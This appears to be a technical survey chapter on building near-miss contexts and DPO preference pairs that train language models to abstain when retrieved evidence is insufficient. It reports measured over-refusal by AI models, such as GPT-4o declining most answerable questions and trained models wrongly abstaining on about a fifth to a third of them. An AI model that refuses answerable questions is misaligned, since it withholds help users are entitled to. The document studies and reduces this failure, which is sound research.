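Builders can usually discard doubtful cases and still have enough data, because a large collection offers many more candidates than they need. However, the closest near-misses are often the doubtful ones, so a strict filter can leave a clean but easy dataset. Removing whole topic families can have the same effect. Builders can check for this by measuring how often the untrained model abstains on the remaining contexts. If it abstains about as often as it does on random passages, the filter has removed most of the difficulty along with the errors.

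## Making near-miss contexts by editing

A builder can also make a near-miss from a sufficient context by editing one fact that the answer depends on. For example, a longer passage about the invented bridge might read: "The Harlow bridge opened to road traffic in 1931. J. Pell designed its rail deck. Trains began crossing it in 1934." Deleting the last sentence removes the date the bridge opened to rail traffic, but the passage is still about the bridge.

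If the training data includes both the original context and the edited one, a model that follows the topic-match rule answers both and gets one wrong. This corresponds to $h=1$ in the two-feature model. The two versions share their source, style and most of their words, so only the missing fact and any other traces of the edit can predict the label. With a retrieved near-miss, the source, style or wording might also predict it.

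### Counterfactual data and contrast sets

The idea comes from work on other language tasks. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers then trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text word by word, to classify the reviews.

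| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network trained on original reviews relied partly on cues such as a film's genre, which the workers left alone when they reversed the verdict. Training on both original and revised reviews reduced this reliance, though some of the gain may have come from having more data. The network trained only on revised reviews did badly on the originals, which is a reason to keep unedited examples in abstention data too. BERT did better on the revised reviews. But on another task, deciding whether one sentence implies another, it lost more than 30 points when workers had revised the first sentence.

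*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) uses small edits to test models. A contrast set contains examples close to an original, each with its correct label, and a model passes only if it gets every one right. The share of sets a model passes is its contrast consistency. On the Harlow pair, a model that always answers and a model that always abstains are each right half the time, but both have a consistency of zero.

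Edits can be larger than the minimum needed. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits tend to be simplistic. Adding the looser rewrites of film reviews they generated to the training data improved sentiment classifiers, in some settings by more than hand-made edits did. For abstention, looser rewrites would add variety, but each extra change could make the sufficient and insufficient versions differ in an unintended way.

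### Removing sentences and links

The table shows four edits, from coarse to fine, with a change to the question last.

| Edit | Question | Context | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the answer sentence | When did the Harlow bridge open to rail traffic? | "The Harlow bridge opened to road traffic in 1931. J. Pell designed its rail deck." | When trains started |
| Remove one link in a chain | When did trains begin crossing the bridge whose rail deck J. Pell designed? | "The Harlow bridge opened to road traffic in 1931. Trains began crossing it in 1934." | Which bridge has Pell's deck |
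| Delete the date | When did the Harlow bridge open to rail traffic? | "The Harlow bridge opened to road traffic in 1931. J. Pell designed its rail deck. Trains began crossing it." | The year |
| Change the question | When did the Harlow bridge open to pedestrians? | The full passage | Anything about pedestrians |

When a context contains several passages, the coarsest edit is to remove a whole passage. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built reinforcement learning data this way. They retrieved a fixed number of passages for each question with several search systems. For half of the examples, they replaced the labeled supporting passages with distracting ones. For the other half, they made sure that the supporting passages were present. Every context therefore had the same number of passages. Because they removed only the labeled supporting passages, an unlabeled passage containing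 the answer could remain and produce a false negative.

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) removes support more thoroughly. Its questions require two to four steps, or hops. To work out who succeeded the first president of Namibia, a reader has to learn that the first president was Sam Nujoma and then that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. To make a question unanswerable, the researchers choose one hop and exclude every passage that mentions its answer, even if the passage wasn't labeled as support. The full dataset has about 50,000 questions in contrasting pairs.

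Removing a link doesn't work if the remaining text makes the answer easy to guess. In the second row of the table, the context mentions only one bridge, so a model might answer "1934" without knowing whose deck it has. Trivedi and colleagues found the same weakness in an older dataset. One of its questions asked which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* was known for, and the context mentioned only one person known for a satirical novel. They filter out such cases by hiding the first hop's answer in the second question and checking whether a trained model can still answer it. A builder could fix the Harlow example by adding a second bridge with its own opening date.

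Deletion also fails when the deleted part wasn't needed. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, measured this on 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives example sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver works out the rules and translates new sentences. The researchers gave each example $j$ a Question Damage Score,

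$$D_Q(j)=\big|\{q:\text{ some word needed for } q \text{ appears in example } j \text{ and in no other}\}\big|.$$

In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only one example contained the word for "is", which two questions needed. Forty-six puzzles had at least one example with a score above zero. In the other seven, deleting any single example left every question answerable by this measure. A builder can do the same with passages by counting, for each sentence, the questions that depend on a fact that appears only in that sentence.

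Majmudar and Filatova then deleted either a random example or the one with the highest score, and told three models from 2026 to abstain when the context was insufficient. The table shows the number of puzzles on which a model abstained after the deletion but not before.

| Model | Random deletion | Most damaging deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 53 | 0 of 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 53 | 11 of 53 |
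| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 53 | 2 of 53 |

These low counts are weak evidence that the models failed to notice missing information. They cover whole puzzles, but a deletion usually damages only some of the questions. A solver can also sometimes reconstruct a missing word from related forms. Given the answer key, Gemini judged 13 of the 46 damaged puzzles still solvable. The puzzles are also public, so the models may have remembered some answers. On a Cherokee puzzle, Gemini's score rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after an example that Gemini had judged essential was deleted.

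### Removing single phrases

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, studied much finer deletions. They deleted phrases that a sentence can lose and still be grammatical, such as prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses, parts of dates, and words that modify nouns or verbs. They found these phrases with software that labels parts of speech and sentence structure. They also deleted whole sentences when the evidence had more than one.

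They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on three fact-checking datasets: FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC. They then edited evidence for test claims that all three models had classified correctly. For human labeling, they chose 1,000 edited examples whose evidence all three models still classified as sufficient, 1,000 whose evidence all three classified as insufficient, and 1,000 on which the models disagreed. Three people judged each example, with high agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.81).

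| Models' verdict after the deletion | Insufficient according to people | Deleted part was irrelevant | Deleted part was repeated elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say sufficient | 430 | 524 | 46 |
| Models disagree | 823 | 150 | 27 |
| All say insufficient | 972 | 18 | 10 |

The models detected missing information in only 21 percent of cases when the deleted phrase was an adverbial modifier, compared with 63 percent when it was part of a date. One claim, for example, was that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" a screenplay. Without "heavily", the evidence still showed that he revised it, but not by how much. The percentages are better for comparing kinds of phrase than as general error rates, because the researchers chose the examples according to the models' verdicts.

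They also used the deletions for training. For each model, they added edited evidence as a negative if the other two models classified it as insufficient. They then took a sentence that shared many words with the claim but did not settle it. They added this sentence to the full evidence to make another sufficient example, and used it alone as another negative. The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100, averaged over the labels) on the human-labeled examples before and after this training.

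| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 59.5 → 67.2 | 59.1 → 69.6 | 63.0 → 68.6 |
| HoVer | 58.2 → 75.0 | 64.8 → 77.1 | 66.3 → 76.1 |
| VitaminC | 58.5 → 72.9 | 69.1 → 75.8 | 66.6 → 75.1 |

The largest gain is 17.8 points in the paper's abstract but 16.8 in its detailed results, for BERT on HoVer. A contrastive loss on the same examples also helped, usually by less. F1 on the ordinary test sets rose in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 2.6 points, so the models did not improve simply by calling more evidence insufficient. After training, the FEVER and HoVer models also rejected evidence that shared more words with the claim, as expected if they relied less on topic.

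All three models are small and old by current standards, and a current language model could probably detect many of these deletions without training. The labeling results still matter for choosing a filter. When all three models labeled an example insufficient, people agreed 97.2 percent of the time. But at least one model missed the problem in 1,253 of the 2,225 examples that people labeled insufficient, so requiring unanimous agreement would discard all 1,253, including the hardest and most useful near-misses.

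### Changing the question

A builder can leave the passage unchanged and write a question that it doesn't answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues set two requirements for such questions in SQuAD 2.0. The question must be relevant to the passage, so that word overlap doesn't reveal the label. The passage must also contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asks for. They cite an earlier dataset in which 65 percent of the negatives lacked a plausible answer and were therefore easy to identify.

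They sorted 100 of their unanswerable questions by how each differed from what the passage supported. The questions below apply these categories to the full Harlow passage.

| Change | Share | Question about the Harlow bridge | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 9% | What traffic never used the bridge? | Trains |
| Antonym | 20% | When did the bridge close to road traffic? | 1931 |
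| Name, number or date swapped | 21% | What opened to road traffic in 1932? | The Harlow bridge |
| Excluded by a stated fact | 15% | When did the bridge open to cars and trains on the same day? | 1931 |
| Condition that nothing meets | 4% | What traffic used the bridge before 1931? | Trains |
| Other unsupported question | 24% | Who paid for the rail deck? | J. Pell |
| Answerable after all | 7% | | |

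The plausible answers were effective distractors. About half of the wrong responses to unanswerable questions, from both people and machines, exactly matched the plausible but wrong answer the question's writer had marked. Variety in the edits also matters, because the automatic edits in the earlier comparison only swapped names, numbers and antonyms and produced much easier negatives.

### Edits by language models and degrees of insufficiency

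Language models can now make many of these edits. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides 176 editing instructions covering six problems: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and questions that call for opinions or predictions. Each problem has three intensities. At low intensity, the context has a slight flaw but a competent model should still answer. At medium and high intensity, the model should abstain.

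Several models wrote edits and then checked one another's edits, and the researchers kept an edit only if every checker approved it. The checkers often disagreed. On the single-passage version of the benchmark, models approved 91.0 percent of their own edits on average and 82.1 percent of other models' edits. An expert later approved 93.1 percent of a sample from the single-passage version and 88.3 percent of a sample from the multi-document version.

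Ambiguity and missing information were the hardest problems for the models to create. On single passages, the best editors' attempts at these two passed the checks 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with more than 95 percent for contradictions. A builder who asks a language model to leave out a fact should therefore expect to discard a fair number of its attempts.

The best model tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, abstained for the right reason in 73.0 percent of the single-passage cases that called for abstention. In cases with several documents, the best score was 47.4 percent. These scores understate how often models abstained, because abstaining for the wrong reason counted as a failure. GPT-4o failed to abstain in only 4.3 percent of the single-passage cases that called for it, but it also declined to answer more than 60 percent of the answerable questions. These models are all from 2025 or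 earlier.

Work from 2026 distinguishes more kinds of insufficient context. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a benchmark by Zhang and Wu with five levels of evidence, including partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. It also studies questions that a context answers only in part. If the question asks when the Harlow bridge opened to road and to rail traffic, the near-miss passage supports "1931" for the road, and the model should abstain on the railway.

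*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) builds several sets of evidence for each question and measures how sufficient each set is by how often a particular model answers correctly with it. This measure is useful for deciding whether a system should search further, but it's a poor label for whether a model should abstain with a given context. A model that remembered the Harlow date would answer correctly even with the passage about bread ovens, and the method would rate that passage as sufficient.

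For abstention data, a graded series can put several edits on each side of the boundary. The last sentence of the Harlow passage could become any of these:

1. "Trains began crossing it in 1934."
2. "Trains began crossing it three years later."
3. "Trains began crossing it before the war."
4. "Trains cross it every day."

The first two sentences support "1934", since the passage dates the road opening to 1931, and the model should abstain on the last two. The second sentence is especially useful because it teaches a model to answer from indirect support, which the model can learn to reject if it is trained on false negatives.

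### Cues that editing leaves

An edit can accidentally leave cues that reveal the label, and a model may learn to detect the edit instead of the missing fact. Chen and colleagues looked for such cues in six datasets of paired sufficient and insufficient evidence. They measured how often a cue alone ranked the sufficient evidence higher, where chance would be 50 percent.

Deleting text makes a context shorter, which can reveal the label. On one dataset, a score based only on the number of passages ranked the sufficient evidence higher 89.1 percent of the time. A builder should check whether length predicts the label and, if it does, replace the deleted text with text of similar length on the same topic. The replacement can also reveal the label. When Chen and colleagues swapped a needed passage in HotpotQA for a distractor, the distractor covered a median of 4.6 percent of the question's words,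 weighted by rarity, compared with 44.8 percent for the original. A score based on this coverage was right 94.1 percent of the time. Adding the same 20 passages to both contexts reduced that to 51.0 percent, but a classifier that read only the passages still reached 74.3 percent. It is therefore better to choose replacements that overlap with the question about as much as the text they replace.

**Broken flow.** If a builder deletes the first sentence of the Harlow passage, "its rail deck" no longer refers to anything. Restricting deletions to optional phrases helps, but a model could still learn that edited text calls for abstention. The remedy is to edit sufficient contexts too, by deleting facts that the question doesn't need. The low-intensity edits in *RefusalBench* would serve this purpose. It is even better to use each edited passage with two questions:

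| Deleted sentence | Who designed the rail deck? | When did trains begin crossing the bridge? |
|---|---|---|
| The one about trains | Answer "J. Pell" | Abstain |
| The one about J. Pell | Abstain | Answer "1934" |

Each passage and each question now appears once with each label, so neither alone predicts the label. A builder can check this by testing whether a classifier given only the passage predicts the label better than chance.

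**Missing answer types.** The passage without J. Pell mentions no person, so a model could abstain on the "who" question just because no name is available. Chen and colleagues report a result that fits this concern. They trained a small model to find possible answers, using negatives in which other text on the topic replaced the answer sentences. It ranked 99.4 percent of pairs correctly in validation but only 50.8 percent on a dataset of invented news, whose articles still contained plausible answers after the needed fact was removed. That dataset's evidence sets could also be very large, which may explain part of the drop. Software that tags names, dates and numbers can check that every insufficient context contains something of the right type. Here, naming the engineer who inspected the bridge would be enough.

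After a fact is deleted, the passage may still repeat it elsewhere or let a reader work it out. Chen and colleagues discarded the small model's training negatives if the answer's wording remained. This is a reasonable start, but it misses paraphrases and answers that can be calculated from the remaining text. After the edit, a strong model should try to answer the question from the whole context and quote its support, and a person should check a sample of the results. For questions with several hops, the test should cover the answer to each hop.

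Editing the question leaves the passage intact but can make unanswerable questions sound different from answerable ones. On SQuAD 2.0, a classifier that read only the question correctly predicted whether it was answerable 60.7 percent of the time. For a new Wikipedia dataset, Chen and colleagues used such a classifier to remove the most predictable 8 percent of question groups in each of three rounds. Its accuracy was still 65.6 percent at the end, so dataset builders should measure question-only accuracy again after filtering.

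### Comparison with retrieved near-misses

Retrieved near-misses are usually cheaper than edited ones once a search system exists, although someone still has to check them. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.65 for each revised film review, which took about five minutes. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid $10.50 an hour and allowed seven minutes for up to five questions, or about 25 cents a question if a worker wrote all five in that time. Deleting the sentence that supports the answer automatically costs very little if the builder already knows which sentence it is. Language models cost less than people, but their edits need repeated checking. If four models each write an edit and all four check every edit, one editing instruction requires 20 model calls.

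The safety of the labels depends more on the check than on whether the near-miss was edited or retrieved.

| Near-misses | Number checked | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 questions | 100 | 7.0% |
| Sentence deletions that all three models called insufficient | 400 | 6.8% |
| Phrase deletions that all three models called insufficient | 600 | 0.2% |
| *RefusalBench*, single passage | 180 | 6.9% |
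| *RefusalBench*, several documents | 180 | 11.7% |
| Retrieved evidence in Qiu and colleagues' audit | 250 | 10.8% |

The standards differ because a *RefusalBench* edit could fail for reasons other than its label. Whole-sentence deletions failed more often than phrase deletions, mainly because some of FEVER's evidence included sentences that the claim didn't need. Editing does help with checking, because the builder knows which fact should be missing and can look for it directly, whereas a retrieved passage might answer the question in a way that nobody anticipated.

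Retrieved passages are more realistic than edited ones because they are complete texts that the system could encounter in use. Muhamed and colleagues concede that programmed flaws may not capture the complexity of real ones. But what a model learns from edited evidence can carry over to real searches. Chen and colleagues fitted a small scorer mostly on constructed pairs and tested it on the top five passages from two search systems. It ranked the set with all the labeled support higher 81.3 percent of the time, close to its 83.7 percent on the constructed test pairs. The scorer doesn't generate answers, so this is only indirect evidence about training a model to abstain.

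The best direct evidence favors training on both retrieved and edited negatives. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa abstained on many more unanswerable questions after training on both than after training on retrieved negatives alone, but did slightly worse on answerable questions. A builder who combines the two should therefore include enough edited contexts that still support an answer.

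## Building the preference pairs

To turn contexts into DPO training data, a builder adds two responses to each context and marks which is better. The responses can introduce shortcuts of their own, so they need as much care as the contexts. A full procedure has six steps:

1. Gather sufficient, near-miss and mismatched contexts for each question.
2. Sample several responses to each question and context, including some from the model that is about to go through training.
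3. Label each response as an answer or an abstention, and check each answer against the context.
4. Pair responses to the same question and context. Choose a supported answer when the context is sufficient and an abstention when it isn't.
5. Balance the pairs so that the question alone, the style of the context and the length of the responses don't reveal which response is better.
6. Train the model, but keep some questions, with all their contexts, for testing.

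### Why each question needs pairs in both directions

Suppose that "1934" and the abstention sentence appear as a pair twice, once with a sufficient context and once with an insufficient one. As before, let $u$ measure how far training has shifted the model towards the answer and away from the abstention. A model that ignores the context has the same $u$ both times, so its average loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(u)-\log\sigma(-u)\big].$$

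This loss is lowest at $u=0$, where it equals 0.69, its value before training. At $u=1$ it is 0.81. Making the model generally more likely to answer or to abstain therefore doesn't reduce the loss.

Balancing the number of pairs that favor answering and abstaining is not enough if the two kinds come from different questions. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) sorted questions by whether the model could answer from memory and whether three retrieved passages supported an answer. They preferred abstention only when both sources failed. The share of such questions in training was adjustable, and they set it to 70 percent in several tuning experiments. If the other three groups made up 10 percent each, a model could abstain on every unfamiliar question, answer the rest from memory, and be right 90 percent of the time without reading a passage. If each unfamiliar question instead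 appeared once with a sufficient context and once with an insufficient one, abstaining on all of them would be right only half the time.

### Why some sufficient contexts should be difficult

Word overlap with the question can help a model guess the label, since mismatched passages share few words with the question and BM25 near-misses may share more than the sufficient passage does. Including sufficient passages that are worded differently from the question makes this harder. "Locomotives first crossed the Harlow span in 1934" answers the question about rail traffic, but "Harlow" is the only important word they share.

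Near-misses should also appear in contexts that are sufficient to answer the question. If they appear only when the right response is to abstain, the model may learn to abstain whenever it sees one. Search systems usually return near-misses alongside the passage with the answer, so a model that learned this would abstain too often in use.

Franzone and colleagues guarded against this in their main legal dataset by drawing distractors from the same three sources for both kinds of context. However, none of the distractors came from the supporting passage's section of the manual. Only the sufficient contexts therefore contained a passage from that section, so a finer version of the topic-match rule still fits the labels. A builder could remove this cue by adding other passages from that section to both kinds of context, after checking that they don't answer the question.

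### A full set of pairs for the Harlow bridge

The table applies these principles to the question about rail traffic and a second question about who designed the rail deck. The context includes an invented inspector, M. Reed, as a tempting wrong name.

| Question | Context | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it open to rail traffic? | Road opening 1931, rail opening 1934, inspected by M. Reed | "1934" | Abstention |
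| When did it open to rail traffic? | Road opening 1931, rail opening 1934, inspected by M. Reed | "1934" | "1931" |
| When did it open to rail traffic? | "Locomotives first crossed the Harlow span in 1934" | "1934" | Abstention |
| When did it open to rail traffic? | Road opening 1931, trains three years later | "1934" | Abstention |
| When did it open to rail traffic? | Several near-misses plus the passage on the rail opening | "1934" | Abstention |
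| When did it open to rail traffic? | The same near-misses without that passage | Abstention | "1931" |
| When did it open to rail traffic? | Road opening 1931, rail deck by J. Pell | Abstention | "1931" |
| When did it open to rail traffic? | Road opening 1931, rail deck by J. Pell | Abstention | "1934" |
| When did it open to rail traffic? | Bread ovens | Abstention | "1934" |
| Who designed the rail deck? | Road opening 1931, rail deck by J. Pell | "J. Pell" | Abstention |
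| Who designed the rail deck? | Road opening 1931, rail opening 1934, inspected by M. Reed | Abstention | "M. Reed" |

Five pairs favor an answer over abstention, five favor abstention over an answer, and one compares two answers. The passage about J. Pell appears in both of the first two groups, as sufficient context for one question and a near-miss for the other.

Rejecting "1934" on a near-miss teaches the model not to answer from memory, even when its memory is right. Sun and colleagues did the opposite for questions the model knew, preferring the correct answer even when the passages didn't support it. Their choice suits an assistant that may use its own knowledge, but a builder has to reverse those pairs for a system that must answer only from its documents.

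### How the legal study labeled responses

Franzone and colleagues had four models answer 100 questions, each with six contexts, which gave 2,400 responses. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled the responses on four points:

1. **Behavior:** whether the response attempts an answer, abstains or is unusable.
2. **Faithfulness:** whether the context supports the answer.
3. **Correctness:** whether the answer reaches the same conclusion as the reference answer.
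4. **Completeness:** whether it includes the essential legal point or condition.

When the context was sufficient, the researchers compared two responses on these points in order and chose the one that did better on the first point where they differed. When the context was insufficient, they considered only behavior and preferred abstention. They discarded ties, so 3,600 comparisons produced 1,220 pairs.

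| Preference | Pairs | Average length of chosen response | Average length of rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer over abstention | 610 | 93.9 tokens | 10.6 tokens |
| Abstention over answer | 347 | 11.9 tokens | 104.3 tokens |
| Better of two answers | 263 | 76.6 tokens | 78.4 tokens |

Three more models labeled the same responses as a check. The preferences matched in 91.7 percent of pairs and reversed in 1.2 percent. The four judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a response was an answer or an abstention, and disagreed mainly about the quality of answers. None of them checked whether the contexts labeled insufficient really were, since the researchers had assigned that label based on how they built each context.

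### The length cue

The differences in length matter because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If training lowers the log-probability of each token in a 104-token answer by 0.1, the total falls by 10.4. For the total of a 12-token abstention to change as much, each token's log-probability has to change by about 0.87. Long responses can therefore dominate the DPO margin. Always preferring the longer response is also a partial shortcut, since it would be right in about 610 of the 957 pairs that compare an answer with an abstention.

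Franzone and colleagues had Ministral-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, rewrite the short responses:

- It expanded chosen abstentions into two or three sentences that explained what was missing.
- It replaced rejected abstentions with confident answers that it made up without using the context.
- It replaced very short incomplete answers, such as "No", with longer ones that still left out the essential point.

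They then trained two models with DPO and measured how often each model gave the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. The general pairs came from ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark that compares responses to questions and other tasks that come with a context.

| Training pairs | Gemma 2 2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General | 66.4% | 67.6% |
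| Legal, original lengths | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General and legal, original lengths | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Legal, balanced lengths | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General and legal, balanced lengths | 81.4% | 84.9% |

Balancing the lengths helped far more than adding general pairs, but some of the gain may come from the rewriting itself. Ministral-8B rewrote training and test pairs with the same instructions, so the trained models could have learned to recognize its style.

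The rewriting also removed every legal pair in which abstention was the rejected response. A model could now order all 957 legal pairs correctly, without judging whether the context was sufficient, by preferring abstentions to answers and answers drawn from the context to made-up ones. It would be safer to balance the lengths by expanding the rejected abstentions too, so that long abstentions appear among both the chosen and the rejected responses.

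The general benchmark gives better evidence because the researchers didn't rewrite its pairs. After training on both datasets, Ministral-8B preferred abstention in 78.0 percent of the benchmark's pairs with insufficient contexts, up from 30.0 percent. With sufficient contexts, it preferred the answer over abstention in 93.0 percent, up from 74.4 percent. A greater preference for abstaining can't explain both gains. However, each figure is based on only about 50 pairs, and many of the training pairs came from the same benchmark.

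All these figures measure a reward model's choice between two existing responses. Franzone and colleagues did not test what the trained models would write. A model could rank an abstention above the wrong answer in a pair and still generate a different wrong answer.

### Choosing the rejected responses

The pairs should therefore include the mistakes that the model is likely to make. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

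$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

DPO makes a response more probable where it is chosen more often than it is rejected. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. In their experiments, changing the quality of only the rejected responses made little difference. In abstention data, the chosen response on an insufficient context is often a fixed sentence, so its quality depends mainly on whether abstaining is right. A false negative makes abstaining wrong, and so lowers the quality of the chosen response, which affects DPO most.

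Sun and colleagues, however, found that the rejected responses mattered a great deal. For questions where the model should abstain, they used three kinds of rejected response: the reference answer, wrong answers the model gave without passages, and wrong answers it gave with them. The trained model abstained on 65.0 percent of the questions where it should have, compared with 38.5 percent when the two kinds of wrong answer were left out of training.

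The findings are compatible if the rejected responses have to cover the model's mistakes but don't otherwise need to be especially good or bad. Pan and colleagues prove, in an idealized setting, that DPO doesn't change the probability of a high-reward response that never appears in the data. The same could happen with a wrong answer. If a model tends to answer "1931" on the Harlow near-miss but the only rejected response is "1934", training lowers the probability of an answer the model wasn't going to give. A real network shares parameters between responses, so "1931" may become less likely too, but sampling rejected answers from the model is more reliable.

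### DPO and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the chosen response and does not use the rejected one. Franzone and colleagues compared it with DPO on the same general and length-balanced legal pairs.

| Ministral-8B | General test pairs | Legal test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.3% | 58.3% |
| DPO | 72.7% | 91.7% |

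DPO had an advantage in this comparison because it trains directly on the difference between two responses, which is also what the test measures. Supervised fine-tuning makes the chosen response more probable but doesn't directly lower the probability of the rejected one.

The 91.7 percent accuracy is for 156 legal test pairs, while the earlier 84.9 percent also includes 124 validation pairs, which implies an accuracy of about 77 percent on the validation pairs. The paper lists computing time for rewriting the training and test pairs but not the validation pairs. If the validation pairs kept their original wording, their lower accuracy would support the concern that the model learned to recognize the rewriting.

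Sun and colleagues tested generated answers instead. They started with a Llama 2 7B model already trained to handle irrelevant passages but not to abstain. They combined DPO with supervised fine-tuning and a small additional loss for classifying whether the model's memory and the passages each contained the answer, then removed one loss at a time. The paper doesn't report over-refusal, so the last column gives values derived from its other figures. A question counts as answerable if either the model's memory or the passages contain the answer.

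| Training | Correct answers on answerable questions | Abstention on the rest | Implied over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Without DPO | 38.8% | 78.6% | 54% |
| Without supervised fine-tuning | 54.6% | 3.5% | 1% |
| All three losses | 63.7% | 65.0% | 21% |

Training with only the imitation loss taught the model to abstain far too often, and removing that loss almost eliminated abstention. Sun and colleagues believe DPO tends to make rejected responses less likely without making the chosen one likely enough. If a model has never abstained, making its wrong answers less likely may lead to different wrong answers. Maniyar and colleagues' legal model often abstained before training, which may be why DPO worked for it without an imitation loss.

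### Three mixtures of "I don't know" examples

Joren and colleagues show what can go wrong when a builder relabels only some of the insufficient contexts. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B by imitation on 2,000 examples from MuSiQue and, separately, on 2,000 from HotpotQA, another dataset of multi-step questions. One mixture kept every reference answer, another changed 400 random answers to "I don't know", and a third made the same change to 400 answers whose contexts a model had judged insufficient.

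| Version | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: abstained | MuSiQue: wrong | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: abstained | HotpotQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 400 random changes | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| 400 changes on insufficient contexts | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

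Models trained on either "I don't know" mixture abstained slightly more and gave fewer correct answers than the model trained on answers only. But all three abstained less than the original model. On MuSiQue, the share of correct answers fell by 8.4 points while abstention rose by at most 2.2 points, so most of the lost correct answers became wrong answers.

The labels help explain why the model learned so little about abstaining. Only 44 percent of the HotpotQA examples had sufficient context, so a sample of 2,000 contained about 1,120 examples with insufficient context. Changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 of these left about 720 that still trained the model to give an answer the context didn't support. Even a model that could judge sufficiency perfectly would therefore have learned to answer more often than not when the context was insufficient. Changing answers at random gave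 even less guidance, because it put "I don't know" on both sufficient and insufficient contexts.

The drop in correct answers is harder to explain. Replacing 400 answers left the model with fewer examples of answering, and the random mixture also discouraged some answers that the context supported. Training was also unstable, with results varying widely between checkpoints. Joren and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the most correct answers, which may have favored versions that rarely abstained. A builder should at least relabel or remove every example with insufficient context, since each one that keeps its answer teaches the model to guess.

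### Where the insufficient contexts come from

The two studies that trained models to generate abstentions with DPO used very different insufficient contexts. Maniyar and colleagues used random passages, whereas Sun and colleagues used passages retrieved for the question that GPT-4o labeled as not supporting the answer. On 100 examples, GPT-4o's labels matched the majority label of three human annotators 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for labels based on searching for the answer's wording. Most of the retrieved contexts were probably near-misses, though Sun and colleagues didn't classify them by topic.

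| Study | Insufficient contexts | Abstention when it was right, before and after | Over-refusal, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maniyar and colleagues | Random passages | 87.3% → 99.3% | 53.2% → 1.5% |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Retrieved passages | 0% → 65.0% | 0% → about 21% |

The higher figures may only mean that random passages are easier to reject, since each study tested its model on the kind of insufficient context used in training. The models and questions also differed, so these results don't show that random passages make better training data.

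Maniyar and colleagues also tested their full system with four retrieved passages per question, which probably included many near-misses. The similarity of its answers to the reference answers rose from 0.848 to 0.866. But the systems they compared also differed in how they retrieved passages, and the score doesn't measure whether the model abstained when the passages were insufficient. The paper describes one case in which the original model answered from unrelated treaty provisions and the trained model abstained, but the topic-match rule would have produced the same improvement.

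### Over-refusal after training

Using more pairs that favor abstention can make a model abstain more, but it usually increases over-refusal too. Sun and colleagues found that the balance between correct and mistaken abstentions improved until about 70 percent of the training examples favored abstention, then got worse. As that share rose, the models correctly answered fewer of the answerable questions. The main results imply over-refusal rates of about 21 percent for Llama 2 7B, 12 percent for Llama 2 13B and 17 percent for Llama 3 8B.

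In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested the same training method on newer models and compared it with their own, which gives more weight to examples where the model's memory and the passages conflict. Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B imply an over-refusal rate of about 27 percent for the older method and 31 percent for theirs, although theirs scored better overall.

Shin and colleagues also tested a Qwen3 8B model on questions about events from 2010 to 2025, using news articles that contained the answer and versions of them with altered names or other details. The model trained with the older method abstained on most questions that called for it but answered few of the others correctly. Shin and colleagues think it had memorized refusal patterns from the training data. It may also have learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. That would work well on Sun and colleagues' training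 data but badly on recent events, even when the passages contain the answer. Testing the same unfamiliar questions with and without a supporting passage would show how much the model relies on familiarity.

### Reinforcement learning

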